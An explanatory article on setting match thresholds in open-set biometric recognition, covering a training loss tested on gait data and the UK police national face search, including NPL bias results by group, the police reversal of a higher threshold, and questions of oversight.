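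A stranger causes a false positive if even one gallery entry scores above the threshold, so only each stranger's highest score matters. With 500 strangers and a 1% limit on false positives, the five with the highest scores determine the threshold for everyone. Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Biometrics* that the usual training losses separate people from each other in general, without focusing on the few strangers whose high scores raise the threshold.

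Their training therefore imitates the test. Each batch of images becomes a small gallery and a set of searches, and some people are left out of the gallery to act as strangers. For an enrolled person whose image has a similarity s to their own gallery entry, the detection score is the average of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(s − τ)))

over a set of thresholds τ, which are the strangers' similarities to that same entry. The number α controls how sharply the score changes near τ. With α = 6 and s = 0.70, a stranger at 0.60 contributes 0.65 to the average and a stranger at 0.30 contributes 0.92. Training pushes s up three times as hard on account of the first stranger, because that one is closer to causing an error.

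The loss multiplies the detection score by a second score, which is high when the right person ranks first, so the network has to do well on both. Another term lowers strangers' similarities to enrolled people, with more weight on the higher ones. For a stranger with similarities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 to three enrolled people, it pushes the 0.7 down a little more than twice as hard as the 0.3. If strangers' highest similarities fall, the threshold for a given false positive rate falls too, and the system can accept more enrolled people.

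Su and colleagues tested the parts separately on Gait3D, a collection of video sequences for recognising people by how they walk. At a false positive rate of 1%, the original system missed 86.4% of enrolled people, and the new training reduced this to 83.0%. A search counted as a miss only if the right person scored below the threshold or ranked outside the top 20. The share of searches that ranked the right person first rose only from 64.6% to 64.8%, so nearly all of the improvement was in rejection.

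The gain is modest compared with the variation between trials. Su and colleagues repeated the test with 50 random choices of strangers, and the miss rate had a standard deviation of about five points. They also report improvements for faces and for recognising people across different cameras, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The loss uses its thresholds only during training. The operator still sets the threshold used afterwards, and training only reduces the errors that result from it.

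### The threshold on a national face search

British police use a hand-set limit of this kind. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. A commercial network computes the similarity scores, and a match threshold determines which photographs an officer sees.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of that test. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the 3,513. The table shows the results with a threshold. The columns after the second give the false positive rate, first for everyone and then for four of the groups.

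| Threshold | Right person returned | Everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The near-perfect result without a threshold shows none of this. A false positive also harms someone other than the person in the photograph, because the person in the database whose picture comes up may become a suspect.

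A system can meet a limit on the average while exceeding it for one group. If the police capped false positives at 1% of searches overall, a threshold of 0.85 would meet the limit. If they applied the cap to every group, 0.85 would fail for Black women, and 0.90 is the only threshold in the table that would pass. At 0.90 the inequality is in misses instead of false positives. The system returned the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A miss does not harm the suspect, but it may matter to a victim or to the family of a missing person.

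In December 2025, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian published Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which uses internal documents to describe how police changed the threshold. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but according to the documents, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the month after issuing it, because forces complained of losing investigative leads.

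That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because a search that returns only innocent people also counts as returning a potential match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false positive and lost about 8 of every 100 correct matches. But the test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Stills from security cameras are often much worse, so the forces' complaint may have been partly right, as the study of degraded faces suggests. To settle the question, someone would have had to count how many of the lost matches were correct.

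The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The *Summary* says that the system returns a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the system reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where at least one in ten searches for Black women outside the database produced a false positive. The false-positive rate in real use may be higher, because the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and contains more lookalikes.

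### Who may move the limit

This episode supports both sides of the argument about adjustable limits. The police could reduce the bias with a single order and no retraining, while replacing the network took far longer. By December 2025 the Home Office had bought a new network that it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, but it still had to test the network in operation. A developer with only a trained accept-or-reject output, and no cut-off to adjust, would have had to wait for a new model.

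The threshold was just as easy to change back, which let the police undo the correction within about a month. When anyone in authority can change a threshold, the people it disadvantages will press for a change. Here, the forces saw directly that they were losing leads, while people wrongly returned by a search would seldom have known about it.

Outsiders can audit an adjustable threshold only if they get its value, its history and the error rates at that value. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

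Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, comes closer to this. The government's log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives the threshold for each use, so readers can see at once if someone lowers it. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, one camera compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. The lack of alerts doesn't show whether the system missed anyone, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past.

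Forces also have rules on lowering the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that South Wales Police uses 0.64 and allows a lower value only with "a full rationale" in the application. Suffolk Police uses 0.55 and, according to PoliticsHome, says a lower value might be justified when searching for suspects just after a terrorist attack. Suffolk's threshold isn't necessarily more lenient, because its algorithm uses a different scale. A rule that fixed the false positive rate instead of the score would be easier to compare between forces and would still make sense after a change of algorithm.

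There are good reasons for an exception in an emergency, when people could die if a suspect is missed and officers can check each alert. But a lower threshold also produces more false alerts when officers have the least time to check them.

Human review is the main safeguard in the national search as well. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer examine every potential match, and that a match counts only as intelligence, which needs further evidence before anyone acts on it. In 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match wasn't evidence, and that some acted without enough corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some users had also submitted blurred images or images with several faces. Passing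 the system's threshold may have made a match look more certain to these investigators than it was. Police chiefs had by then reported no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but the number of people questioned by mistake is unknown.

In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog and new laws on police face recognition. To prevent a repeat of 2024, the watchdog would need to learn of any threshold change when it happens, and to see each group's error rates on images like those the police submit.
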